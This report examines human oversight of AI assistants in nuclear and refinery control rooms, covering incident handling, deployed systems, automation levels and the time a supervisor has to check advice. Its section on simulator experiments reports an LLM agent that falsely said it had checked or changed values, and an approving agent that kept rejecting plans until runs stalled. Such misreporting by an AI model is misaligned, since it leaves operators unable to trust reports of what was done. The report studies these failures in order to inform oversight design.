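# Human oversight of AI assistants in nuclear and process-plant control rooms

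## How a control room handles an incident, and what AI is used there now

A small crew runs a nuclear power station or chemical plant from its control room, and brings the process to a safe state from there when something breaks. Computer aids for handling such incidents date from the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Suppliers now offer more ambitious aids called AI assistants, which give the crew summaries, diagnoses or recommendations but do not operate the plant, so a person still decides what to do. How much protection that gives depends on who the person is, what else is happening at the time and what the person can check the advice against.

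### The crew

Job titles in nuclear plants vary by country and company, but the American arrangement is a fair guide. Reactor operators sit at the controls, and each holds a personal licence from the regulator. Only licence holders, or trainees they supervise, may operate controls that change the reactor's power. Operators may shut the reactor down on their own judgement. The shift supervisor holds a senior licence, directs the operators and decides which procedure applies. In an emergency, a senior licence holder may approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if nothing else will protect the public. At many stations, a shift manager ranks above the supervisor, declares the emergency and calls for outside help.

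The independent technical adviser is an engineer whose post was created because of the Three Mile Island accident. The adviser watches the plant as a whole while the crew does the step-by-step work, and objects if the crew's diagnosis does not fit the plant's condition. The adviser does not operate controls or give orders. Field operators work valves and breakers by hand in the plant buildings and report what they find.

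In a refinery or chemical plant, the central figure is the board operator, who runs one or several process units from a bank of screens. Board operators usually have company training but no state licence. They may change the targets of automatic controllers or take manual control, and at a well-run site they may stop the unit without asking permission. A shift lead coordinates the units and settles conflicts between them. Field operators do much the same work as their nuclear colleagues. The nuclear technical adviser has no real counterpart, since process engineers mostly work days and take calls at night.

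Whoever must accept or reject an AI assistant's recommendation is its supervisor, regardless of job title. This will probably be the shift supervisor at a nuclear plant, where a crew is present to challenge the decision, but it may well be a board operator working alone on a refinery's night shift.

### An incident, in order

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. A small pipe break lets water escape, and the pressure drops. A protection system, separate from the equipment that runs the plant from day to day, measures the pressure through several independent channels, often four. When two of them show that the pressure has crossed a limit, the system automatically releases the control rods, which fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Pumps start to inject water. Designers automate these steps,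 which need no human decision, because people are too slow for them. Requiring readings from two channels guards against one broken sensor, but not against common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once, such as the same calibration error in all four channels.

Meanwhile, alarms sound, each signaling that a quantity has crossed a set limit or a machine has changed state, and that an operator should respond. One break pushes many quantities past their limits. The shutdown does too, because most limits are set for a plant at full power, and equipment that stopped as intended can raise alarms alongside equipment that failed. The result is an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

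At a modern Russian unit at Novovoronezh, the computer system behind those alarms holds about 170,000 signals, spread over more than 1,500 screen pages, and the consoles carry more than 700 alarms (Tuchkov, Povarov and colleagues, *Development and validation of the interactive unit start-up procedure*, 2021). Operators there usually have two displays. Trend graphs and the running alarm list fill one, which leaves the other for everything else.

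Nuclear crews next diagnose the problem by following written procedures. At US plants, the operators first make a few checks from memory (did the reactor shut down, do the emergency systems have power, is water going in). The shift supervisor then reads the emergency procedure aloud, and the operators read instruments, act and report back. Russian rules appear stricter. Tuchkov and colleagues write that the safety culture there allows no action from memory.

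Procedures from before Three Mile Island were written for crews that knew what had broken. Current ones start from symptoms, so radiation in a steam line points the crew to a burst tube in a steam generator, and rising pressure in the reactor building points them to a leak inside the building. In case the crew cannot identify the cause or has guessed wrong, a parallel set of checks covers whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water is cooling the core and whether the building is still sealed, all of which matter whatever the cause. The technical adviser usually monitors these checks.

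Handling an incident depends on reliable instrument readings. If a leak fills the reactor building with steam, an ordinary sensor there may fail or, worse, keep producing plausible but wrong numbers. Operators may rely on a "qualified" instrument in an accident because engineers have proved that it meets the standard required for safety use, typically by exposing samples to heat, steam, radiation and shaking. Steam can still make its readings less accurate, so some US procedures print a second set of limits for those conditions.

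Finally, the crew confirms that the plant has responded, because a valve can fail to move even when its switch is in the right position. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators took a panel light to mean the valve was closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other signs, including high temperatures in the pipe downstream, pointed to an open valve, but the crew attributed them to other causes. Another reading suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

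### How a chemical plant differs

A refinery or chemical plant follows much the same sequence, but with different emphasis. Its automatic shutdown system, called a safety instrumented system, closes valves, cuts the feed or sends the contents to a flare. The board operator can often act first. A shutdown costs money and carries its own risks, so many alarms are set some way short of the shutdown limit to give the operator a few minutes to correct the problem. Written procedures for upsets tend to be shorter and leave more to judgement. Processes also vary far more from site to site than reactors do, which makes it harder to share procedures or to test an assistant once for all sites.

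Nuclear and process plants also differ in their hazards. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and still around 1 per cent some hours later, so most of a nuclear crew's work comes after the control rods are in. In a process plant, cutting the feed to a distillation column ends many upsets, but cutting the feed to a vessel does not stop a runaway reaction if the vessel already holds enough material to sustain it. Checking a gas leak can also be dangerous, because the field operator sent to look may walk into the gas.

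### Three kinds of assistant

"AI" covers three quite different kinds of software in this field, and press coverage mixes them freely.

Physics-based assistants use equations to calculate what the plant should be doing, then compare the result with the readings. Rule-based assistants check the readings against conditions that engineers wrote down. An engineer can in principle trace every output to an equation or rule. Both types go wrong when a sensor gives a false reading, when a situation arises that their designers didn't foresee, or when someone modifies the plant without updating the model.

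The best-known example is the Operator Information Support System (OISS) from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. It is built around a digital twin, a software copy of the unit that runs on live plant data. Rosatom's *Novovoronezh NPP Launched AI-Based Unique Digital Operator Assistant* introduces it as "OISS or, as they say today, artificial intelligence". According to РИА Новости's *"Росатом" внедряет "умную" систему поддержки операторов АЭС* (2026), Andrey Butko, who heads the Rosatom subsidiary that makes OISS, described it in May 2026 as a twin with its own algorithms and a platform for adding AI modules safely. He listed machine learning among the plans for later. By that description, OISS is one of the systems based on physics and rules, although Rosatom's headline calls it AI-based.

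Assistants trained on plant records learn what normal operation looks like, or which patterns came before past faults. Rosatom's AtomMind platform uses machine learning in this way to spot small changes in equipment and forecast where they lead. It is on trial at the Novovoronezh, Leningrad and Beloyarsk plants, and Коммерсантъ's *Российская система на базе платформы «АтомМайнд» запущена на Нововоронежской АЭС* cites a manager as saying that the decision stays with the specialist. In the United States, ThermalLimits.ai forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling-water reactor will run to its heat limits. Its maker, Blue Wave AI Labs, worked on it with the operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. The method's obvious weakness is that plant records contain few serious accidents, so developers have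 to train on simulated ones.

Language-model assistants can read procedures and reports, answer questions and write summaries in ordinary prose. Their answers read equally well when they are wrong. An agent is an AI assistant built on a language model that chooses which data to fetch and which tools to run, so two runs on the same incident may consult different evidence. Rosatom has a platform for building such agents, called Kognitron. *В «Росатоме» разработали решение для создания ИИ-агентов* (CNews, 2026), a product announcement, lists an assistant for plant operators as a possible use of the platform, not as an installed system. The assistant would find instructions and diagrams and explain the order of steps in approved procedures.

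Gu Shenjie, a deputy director at the Shanghai Nuclear Engineering Research and Design Institute, sees a basic conflict between AI's "black box" character and the nuclear requirement that engineers be able to verify a system. In 第一财经's *中国核电规模世界第一，电站“中枢神经”技术挑战凸显* (2026), Gu argues that AI's prospects in the industry depend on solving its problems with transparency, explainability and trustworthiness. This objection applies much more strongly to learned models and language models than to rules an engineer can read.

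### What supervision has to achieve

Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve a recommended action before anyone carries it out. By itself this guarantees little, since the person can approve without looking. Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, which means following automated advice, or assuming all is well when the software gives no warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead a supervisor to act on wrong advice although other instruments contradict it (an error of commission), or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). Omissions are probably harder to guard against, because there is no recommendation on the screen to question.

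The defence is verification, which means checking that the evidence for a recommendation exists, is current and supports it. Verification requires an evidence chain, which is the path from the recommendation back through the inferences behind it to instrument readings, procedures and records.

Nearly every experiment on operators involves two more concepts, situation awareness and workload. Situation awareness is knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading. Workload is the mental demand a task puts on an operator, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire or physiological signals. Software that does the diagnosing can lower workload but leave the operator knowing less about the plant, although suppliers often promise to improve both awareness and workload.

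The people behind OISS seem divided on this. In the РИА Новости report, Butko presents it as progress that the system gives operators ready-made solutions and moves their thinking to the level of visual perception. Tuchkov and colleagues, who work at the plant and at the firm that developed the software, cite an older Russian study's warning that operators may detach themselves from the process and lose their critical approach if a procedure is too automated. Operators need that critical approach to supervise a system that gives them ready-made solutions.

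### Where deployment stands in late 2026

American nuclear plants have quickly adopted AI for paperwork. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October report in IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI this year and most accepted. Plants document every potential problem, from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor. The start-up Nuclearn, which claims more than 65 US partners, sells tools that help staff search those records, find out how someone solved a similar problem before and file reports faster. According to the magazine, the language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

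The consultancy ScottMadden has tracked more than 60 AI deployments in the US nuclear fleet, used for document search, corrective action (the handling of defect reports), outage planning and equipment reliability. Roughly 60 per cent are in active use but have no figure for their operating benefit. Staff say the tools save time, but few utilities can put a value on it.

The most prominent project is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the California company Atomic Canyon opened to the whole US nuclear fleet on 18 August 2026. Atomic Canyon developed it with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts so far. A Knowledge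 Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. An Operating Experience Assistant searches accounts of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Staff at several companies, including Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, tried them for six months.

A companion product, Neutron, works within a single plant, using that plant's own procedures, licensing documents and maintenance history. These are all written records, not live instrument readings. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced Neutron's installation at Diablo Canyon in California. The company's phrase "everyday operational use" refers to office use.

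A third part of NIVA, a troubleshooting module, would come closer to the control room. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, an EPRI slide deck for a symposium of the US regulator, said the module would help write plans for degraded components or system conditions and scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026. In August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. Austin marked every screenshot in the deck as unverified output. Engineers ordinarily write the plan for a degraded pump, but a shift supervisor with a failing pump could easily put the same question to the software, so a plant needs to decide beforehand how far the crew may act on the answer. Nobody in the American discussion is proposing to give AI the controls. Zhao, one of the researchers quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of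 AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), says the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors.

Refineries have gone further. Honeywell (2025), a large maker of plant control systems, reported a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant with control-room operators at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The software monitored the delayed coking unit, which turns the heaviest residue of crude oil into lighter products and solid coke. It forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. The product was on sale by April 2026. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives the average warning as 5 to 10 minutes and also mentions a pilot at Chevron. The assistant uses language models to analyse site data as it arrives and warn operators of potential problems. Neither account reports how many forecast events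 did not occur or how many upsets the software missed, so the five successes are hard to judge.

In October 2026 Honeywell followed with Forge Plant Cognition, which uses agents to interpret operating data and is meant to recommend corrective actions. It goes first to the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, where the main stated aim is higher throughput. Two gas-fired power plants also have an AI assistant.

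The clearest case of an assistant in use in a nuclear control room is OISS, which went into trial operation at Novovoronezh unit 6 in the summer of 2025, according to RusCable.Ru's *На Нововоронежской АЭС заработал уникальный цифровой помощник оператора* (2025). It covers 360 plant systems and about 200 interactive procedures, warns of deviations and forecasts how an event will develop over the next 30 minutes. Rosatom has since started it at the new Kursk II plant and built it into unit 1 at Rooppur in Bangladesh. According to a Russian news report, *«Росатом» оснастил АЭС «Руппур» в Бангладеш цифровым помощником операторов* (2026), it was already taking part in start-up operations at Rooppur by October 2026, and its recommendations there draw on more than 80 sets of instructions, including emergency ones. So it gives advice for incidents as well as routine work.

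There is little evidence on how well crews work with the system. In 2019 Tuchkov and colleagues validated one function, the interactive start-up and shutdown procedures, in the real control room at Novovoronezh. The software collects the readings for each step, checks whether the plant is ready for the next one, and records who confirmed what and when. The plant took control-room staff off shift to test the software at an extra workstation, so they had no other duties. They compared its display with the actual state of the equipment and its instructions with the approved documents, and noted the discrepancies. Afterwards they said it was easy to use and reduced information overload. These opinions came from colleagues of the developers and concerned a planned start-up. The paper reports no timings, error counts or runs in which the software gave the crew a wrong answer.

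## Deciding what the assistant may do during an incident

OISS collects readings, forecasts how an event will develop and recommends steps from the procedures. A plant with such a system may want to use only some of these functions during an incident. The choice depends on the consequences of a wrong output and on what the supervisor would have to check to notice the error.

### Four stages and ten levels

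*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a burst tube in a steam generator, these would be collecting the alarms and readings, working out that a tube has burst, deciding to isolate that steam generator, and closing its valves. Designers can choose how far to automate each stage separately.

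An older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank describes degrees of automation. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. Human-in-the-loop control goes no higher than level 5. At level 6, a supervisor who is too busy to answer has in effect approved the action.

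Parasuraman and colleagues would judge each setting first by its effect on operators' workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Some researchers doubt that the scheme predicts those effects on operators well. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is probably safest to treat the scheme as a list of decisions to make, and to run trials to find out how a crew will perform.

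### Filtering alarms and summarising the plant's state

An assistant that sorts or highlights alarms is much safer than one that removes them from the list. Crews most need filtering during an alarm flood, but a bad filter can hide the one alarm that matters, and the supervisor cannot question an alarm that never appeared. The only real way to check the filter is to go back to the full list, which is the work the filter was supposed to save.

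A less obvious drawback of filtering alarms is that it changes the pattern that experienced operators have learned to recognise. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, points out that operators often use alarms for pattern recognition, to get an overview of the plant. This also makes alarms a plausible job for a language model, which Bye suggests might work as an add-on to the operators' own analysis.

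A wrong summary can give everyone in the room the same wrong picture, and later decisions are then based on it. The supervisor has to check that the numbers are right and current, and that the summary doesn't omit anything or misstate what the numbers mean.

Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, tried a language model in this role on a rig at Texas A&M University. Three loops of piping carry heat away from four electric heaters with a combined output of up to 15.7 kilowatts, about as much as a small domestic boiler. The rig has no nuclear fuel, and its control rod is a motorised stand-in. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 31 measurements and a digital twin's forecast of the rig after a planned increase in power. They asked it to analyse the rig's present state, forecast the next one and point out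 risks.

The model copied the numbers correctly and gave the right temperature limits, but it compared readings from an idle rig with the forecast for a rig under power. It attributed the difference to "insufficient heat generation" and "inadequate heat transfer", when the rig was cold because operators had not yet raised the power. A supervisor could catch this mistake only by knowing which numbers were measurements and which were forecasts.

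Lim and colleagues present the case as a success, though no operators took part. They say the model advised 5 per cent steps and 30-second holds, but the reply they print only advises moving the control rod gradually. They also report that the model flagged false readings they had planted, such as negative flow rates, but they give no count.

Operators may also learn the plant's state by asking the assistant. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) considers operators who type questions into a chat window instead of collecting sensor readings by hand, and calls this a "fundamental shift" in how they work. If an answer is wrong, an operator who misses the error may draw a wrong conclusion, and one who spots it may trust the tool less.

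Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers with routine surveillance and work orders in mind, not emergencies. Their own experiments were still under way. The earlier studies found conflicting effects of risk. In some, higher risk led participants to spend longer verifying automated answers and to be more accurate. In others, it led them to rely on automation more than on human teammates, or to use automation less. Nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

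If operators ask an assistant for readings during an incident instead of checking the panel, they could miss important information as well as get an occasional wrong number. An operator who reads a pressure on the panel also sees the temperature next to it, while a chat window returns only what the operator thought to ask for. The crew at Three Mile Island believed the relief valve was shut, so they would have had little reason to ask about the pipe downstream of it.

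### Proposing a diagnosis and choosing a procedure

A wrong diagnosis sends the crew after the wrong fault and, worse, gives them a reason to explain away readings that don't fit. The supervisor should look for those readings first, and ask what the instruments would show if the diagnosis were false. The assistant should never replace the parallel checks on shutdown, cooling and containment.

Bye asks whether a language model used for diagnosis would always have to be right, and whether it should present final diagnoses or explore possible causes. A model that explores causes seems much easier to supervise. A list of three possible causes, each with the reading that would rule it out, prompts the crew to check the instruments, while a single confident answer gives them a reason not to.

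Another option is to keep the language model out of the diagnosis itself. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, finds faults by automated reasoning and then uses a language model to explain them. *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a digest of six reports on AI agents in nuclear plants, gives language models a larger role. It assigns decisions that depend on a fixed threshold to rule-based software and diagnosis that needs wider knowledge to a language model, with human review as a further layer.

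Choosing the wrong procedure is harder to notice, because the crew carries out orderly steps for an event that isn't happening. The supervisor has fairly little to check, though. Each procedure lists the conditions for entering it, and the supervisor can compare them with current readings.

In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes that a software agent handling procedures may fetch entry conditions and cautions, but should not claim that the plant meets those conditions unless a person or system has queried the relevant data and recorded the time. Hildebrandt also warns that agents drift out of their roles. An agent asked only to find a procedure may start recommending a strategy, and one asked to list alarms may start naming a cause. Because each agent works from a snapshot of the plant, its answer can be well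 reasoned but out of date by the time it appears.

Finding the right text isn't easy either. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) tested language models on questions about nuclear documents. The best reached accuracies as high as 100 per cent, but slight changes to the wording of a question could produce wrong answers, and answering a question typically took 8 minutes. An office worker could easily check an answer by rewording the question, but a crew dealing with a burst tube probably can't wait even for the first answer.

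### Recommending an action, and taking it

The assistant's recommendation can be wrong because of a false reading, a bad diagnosis or the wrong procedure, or because it calls for equipment that is out of service, such as a pump. The supervisor has to check each of these, as well as how the action would affect the rest of the plant and whether the crew could undo it.

Software that carries out actions itself is not an AI assistant as this report uses the term. Researchers have built such systems on simulators, and their work shows what an approval step does and does not control. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has published the most detailed series of papers, using a training simulator of a small pressurised-water reactor.

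Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, connected a language model to documents, a prediction module and a simulator's controls. In one experiment, the model had to respond to an abnormal concentration of boron, a neutron absorber that operators dissolve in the cooling water to help control the reactor. In another, it had to write a new procedure patterned on an existing manual. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model could execute commands and adapt operating parameters.

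*LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025), a conference paper from the same group, gives more detail about what went wrong. The software asked the user to approve each step of a procedure, but occasionally it then reported that it had checked a variable or changed a value when it had done neither. It did the work once the user explicitly told it to again. Like the panel light at Three Mile Island, such a report shows only what was supposed to happen. Even when the software needs approval for each step, only the instruments can show what it did.

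Lee and colleagues also timed ten reactor heat-ups by the software and ten by hand. The software was more consistent and about 7 per cent faster. They don't say who did the manual runs or whether that person had a licence.

In those systems, the operator had to start the conversation, but in *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025), the software starts it. Simple rules detect when a control rod has dropped too low or power has risen too high. The language model then summarises the problem, proposes a plan and waits for approval before acting. This process worked in all 20 runs, and the software never acted before approval.

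The 20 runs provide very little evidence about supervision, because the operator who approved each plan had also set up the fault, and no plan was deliberately wrong. The design also has gaps that matter more than the perfect score. It handles one incident at a time and may miss new alerts while it acts, a serious weakness in an alarm flood. A plan that starts from an operator's typed request rather than an alert skips the approval step. When the operator does reply to a request for approval, the reply is in ordinary language, and a button would be safer because the language model has to interpret the reply as yes, no or a question.

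The software did less well on a longer job. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, had GPT-4o shut down the simulated reactor and restart it, a sequence of 26 steps and 66 actions. Over 100 runs, a single agent had a completion rate of 66 per cent. When one agent had to approve another's plans, the rate was 78 per cent. The approving agent stopped bad plans, but sometimes kept rejecting them until the run stalled. No operators took part. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably score higher, but a better model would not by itself fix an approval step that some requests skip.

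### When an adviser becomes part of the control loop

Bye defines the control loop as all the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and counts the operators as part of it. An assistant that advises the operators during an incident is therefore inside the loop, even if it has no connection to a valve, because its output affects the plant through their actions.

Bye builds up the loop in layers. The innermost is ordinary automation, such as a controller that keeps the water in a tank at the right level. Bye gives the example of a chemical-industry tank where a classic controller could not do the job and a trained machine-learning controller did it perfectly. To make such a controller acceptable in a nuclear plant, Bye would first confine it, restricting its inputs and outputs so tightly that engineers can test it for exactly the job it will do. Testing covers what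 can go wrong and how likely that is. Backup safety systems deal with the consequences if the controller fails anyway.

Those backups form the next layer, and Bye does not think that layer is ready for AI. The nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment there. But AI elsewhere in the plant may be tolerable if the safety claim, the argument that the plant will stay safe, depends on the conventional systems and not on the AI.

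Some assistants are much easier to confine than others. Engineers can show, to some extent, that a machine-learning model with a fixed set of sensor inputs gives the same output for the same input, so they can treat it much like other software. A language model that accepts any question and can write any answer is hard to confine. A plant can partly confine it by restricting its data and the form of its output, for instance to a procedure number and the readings that match that procedure's entry conditions.

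Error rates are another reason to rest the safety claim on conventional systems. Bye contrasts the 94 per cent accuracy that AI engineers may quote with the failure rates of around one in a million discussed in nuclear process control. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap still matters. Suppose that 6 answers in 100 are wrong, that 1 in 100 of those is dangerous, and that the supervisor is the only safeguard. To achieve a failure rate of one in a million, the supervisor could miss no more than about 1 dangerous answer in 600. If every wrong answer were dangerous, the limit would be 1 in 60,000. It would be unwise to rely on anyone to be that accurate during an alarm flood.

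The conventional systems, however, protect the plant from bad advice only if the crew lets them work, and at Three Mile Island the crew did not. A plant that wants to rely on these systems should therefore have a separate rule for recommendations to stop, bypass or reduce one of them. The rule should either forbid the assistant from making such recommendations or require much stronger evidence for them.

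Under Bye's definition, an office tool can become a safety matter without any change to its software. Language models are already widely used to search accounts of past events and sort the lessons. Bye sees no regulatory concern as long as the users are engineers looking for improvements. If someone couples the same tool to an online advisory system, or if experts at a remote centre use it while changing the process, it is in the loop and needs the same treatment as any other control-room adviser. A document tool like Atomic Canyon's Neutron would be in the loop if a shift supervisor consulted it about a failing pump and acted on the answer.

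The two uses can be close together. The Texas A&M group behind the testbed also built a tool called RADIANT-LLM. *RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as retrieving nuclear documents with traceable sources. Yang Liu, who leads the group, says in Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) that it does the reading and retrieving, and "you just need to verify". That is reasonable for an engineer who has a few hours to check the output.

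The same article introduces AROMA-GPT as an agent for supervising and controlling advanced reactors, which is a statement of purpose rather than a test result. *Zavier successfully defends his PhD thesis* (Mier, 2026) describes it as one of several systems that Zavier Ndum developed in the group before defending his doctoral thesis in March 2026, all of which follow the same human-in-the-loop framework. Verifying AROMA-GPT's work would be the hardest part of the human's job.

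### How wide should the role be?

The best argument for giving the assistant a wider role is that crews are sometimes overloaded, and a person who can't keep up can't supervise it well. One response is adaptive automation, in which software takes on more work when an operator's workload rises or performance drops, and hands it back later. According to a study for the US regulator, the NRC, the literature presents this as a promising remedy for the lost situation awareness, complacency and fading manual skills common with highly automated systems. The difficulty is that the division of labour then changes during an incident, when the crew is least able to notice.

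New reactors add an economic argument. Han and colleagues expect one team to look after several small reactors from a central control room. An agent at each reactor would propose plans, and a coordinating agent would rank the alerts. Idaho National Laboratory goes further and argues that some advanced reactors will succeed only if their control systems make autonomous decisions and reduce human involvement.

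But a short-staffed crew also has fewer people to check the software. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest where a mistake would do little harm, not necessarily where the crew is busiest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects that developers of autonomous microreactors will most likely have to show, to win regulatory acceptance, that the reactors can stay safe largely by passive means and contain little radioactive material that could escape. Bye can imagine full autonomy for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a plant at a remote underground site, but expects that ordinary industrial plants will still need some human oversight.

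The first argument for keeping the software outside the loop is that engineers who use it for maintenance or planning have time to examine an answer before anyone acts on it. They can still make mistakes, and a maintenance error may stay hidden until an incident exposes it, but human oversight is easier when the plant isn't changing by the minute.

The other reason is the effect of advice on the people who receive it. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight", and doubts that operators who have only monitored for years will still be able to step in. As a "wild idea", Bye suggests software that mixes good and bad advice at random, to keep operators thinking. This could be useful in a training simulator, but in a real incident it would waste the crew's time on deliberate errors. Hildebrandt offers a more practical remedy in Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 3*, where operators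 form their own assessment before they consult the AI, so that they can compare its answer with theirs.

For a large plant with a full crew, the evidence favours starting with limited tasks. The assistant could sort alarms without hiding any, retrieve procedures along with their entry conditions, and list possible causes with the readings that would distinguish them. Single diagnoses and recommended actions should wait until trials have shown that the crew catches the wrong ones, which none of the experiments described above tested.

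Hildebrandt proposes a similar progression in Nuclear AI Wiki's *Graded Autonomy Tiers*. In the first tier the software only displays information. In the second it advises during normal operation, and in the third it also advises in abnormal conditions and emergencies. The third tier requires compulsory checkpoints before any recommendation that matters for safety, evidence that the software's reasoning is independent, and a programme to maintain operators' skills. Regulators would demand more at each tier.

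This is one researcher's proposal, not a regulation. Its weakness is that it puts summaries of plant parameters in the first tier, as passive display, even though a summary can mislead without recommending anything, as the testbed's reply shows. A plant could address this by setting permissions separately for each function and plant condition. For example, it might let the software retrieve procedures at any time but write summaries in an emergency only if every number is shown with its source and time.

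## Working out how much time there is to check a recommendation

A plant that lets an AI assistant advise during an incident has to work out whether the supervisor will have time to check the advice. Human reliability specialists, who estimate how often operators fail at a task, already have a method for this. The NRC and EPRI set it out in 2012 in NUREG-1921, their joint guidelines on how operators respond to fires at nuclear plants. They didn't have AI assistants in mind, but the calculation is the same wherever the advice comes from.

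### The time margin

The method starts from the time window, which runs from the start of an event until an action would come too late. The table gives the symbols from the guidelines, with figures for an invented incident in which an assistant recommends an action and supports it with eight claims about the plant. The supervisor needs 1 minute to read the summary and 75 seconds to check each claim.

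| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Tsw | Time window | 20 min |
| Tdelay | Time from the start until operators acknowledge the first cue, such as an alarm | 3 min |
| Tavail | Time available: Tsw − Tdelay | 17 min |
| Tcog | Time to detect, diagnose and decide; here, reading and checking | 1 + 10 = 11 min |
| Texe | Time to carry out the action, including any travel and fetching of tools | 5 min |
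| Treqd | Time required: Tcog + Texe | 16 min |

The time margin compares the spare time with the time the crew needs:

Time margin = (Tavail − Treqd) / Treqd × 100%

The time margin here is (17 − 16) / 16, or about 6 per cent. With twelve claims to check, the crew would need 21 minutes and have only 17. Analysts treat an action that takes longer than the time available as certain to fail.

There are several ways to make twelve claims fit, again with invented figures:

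| How the crew handles twelve claims | Time required | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One person checks all twelve | 21 min | −19% |
| Two people check six each | 13.5 min | 26% |
| One person checks the four that could change the decision | 11 min | 55% |
| One person checks all twelve, at 20 seconds each | 10 min | 70% |

Sharing the checks takes a second operator away from other work, and a board operator alone on a night shift has nobody to share with. Ranking the claims leaves eight unchecked. Faster checks are the best of these options because operators don't have to skip any claims, but they depend on how the plant's screens are built. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor and found one path through the screens that took 11 interactions in a row. An operator who has to start with a search like that is unlikely to finish a check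 in 20 seconds.

A plant should take its own measurements. The NRC recommends watching crews in a simulator to find out how long they take to diagnose and decide. For a screen that doesn't exist yet, designers could add up the times of basic steps such as reading a value or selecting a control. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, by Yang, Boring and Park, studies how long such steps take.

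The time the assistant takes to run also reduces the time left for checking. Xiao and colleagues' software, an agent that estimates the risk of operator error, can take up to 150 seconds for one part of its analysis, which is as long as two checks take in the invented incident. In that incident, an 8-minute wait for an answer, typical in Idaho National Laboratory's document tests, would leave time to read the summary and check two claims.

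### How much time real incidents allow

The time available varies from seconds to hours. An NRC analysis of a "see-and-flee" scenario gives people in a confined space 60 seconds. Nobody could check a recommendation in that time, so the response has to be automatic or drilled. An example in the fire guidelines has a window of 6 hours, a cue after 90 minutes and a valve that takes a field operator up to 35 minutes to line up, which leaves almost 4 hours for diagnosis and checking.

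Many cases fall in between. An NRC letter describes a loss of cooling at a shut-down reactor in which the water would have boiled in less than 2 hours. The operators restored cooling well before then. After a pipe break, crews at some older pressurised-water reactors have to switch the emergency pumps by hand to a new source of water before the storage tank runs dry. The time they have depends on the size of the break, so a supervisor can't work out how long there is until they know the size.

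A long window doesn't guarantee a good check. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to find the open valve.

Nuclear designers try not to depend on operators at all in the early part of an accident, usually the first 30 minutes in Europe. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects no human action to be necessary for about that long, according to its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). ONR counts from when the plant signals to the operators that a safety system is needed, while western European regulators jointly count from the event. For a cautious safety analysis, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests assuming 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions out in the plant.

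The 30-minute rule is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic study of how long operators need, so the rule doesn't guarantee 30 minutes for checking. It does give the supervisor a good reason to wait. If a plant meets the rule, its automatic systems can handle the accidents it was designed for during that period, and the supervisor rarely needs to approve an early recommendation quickly.

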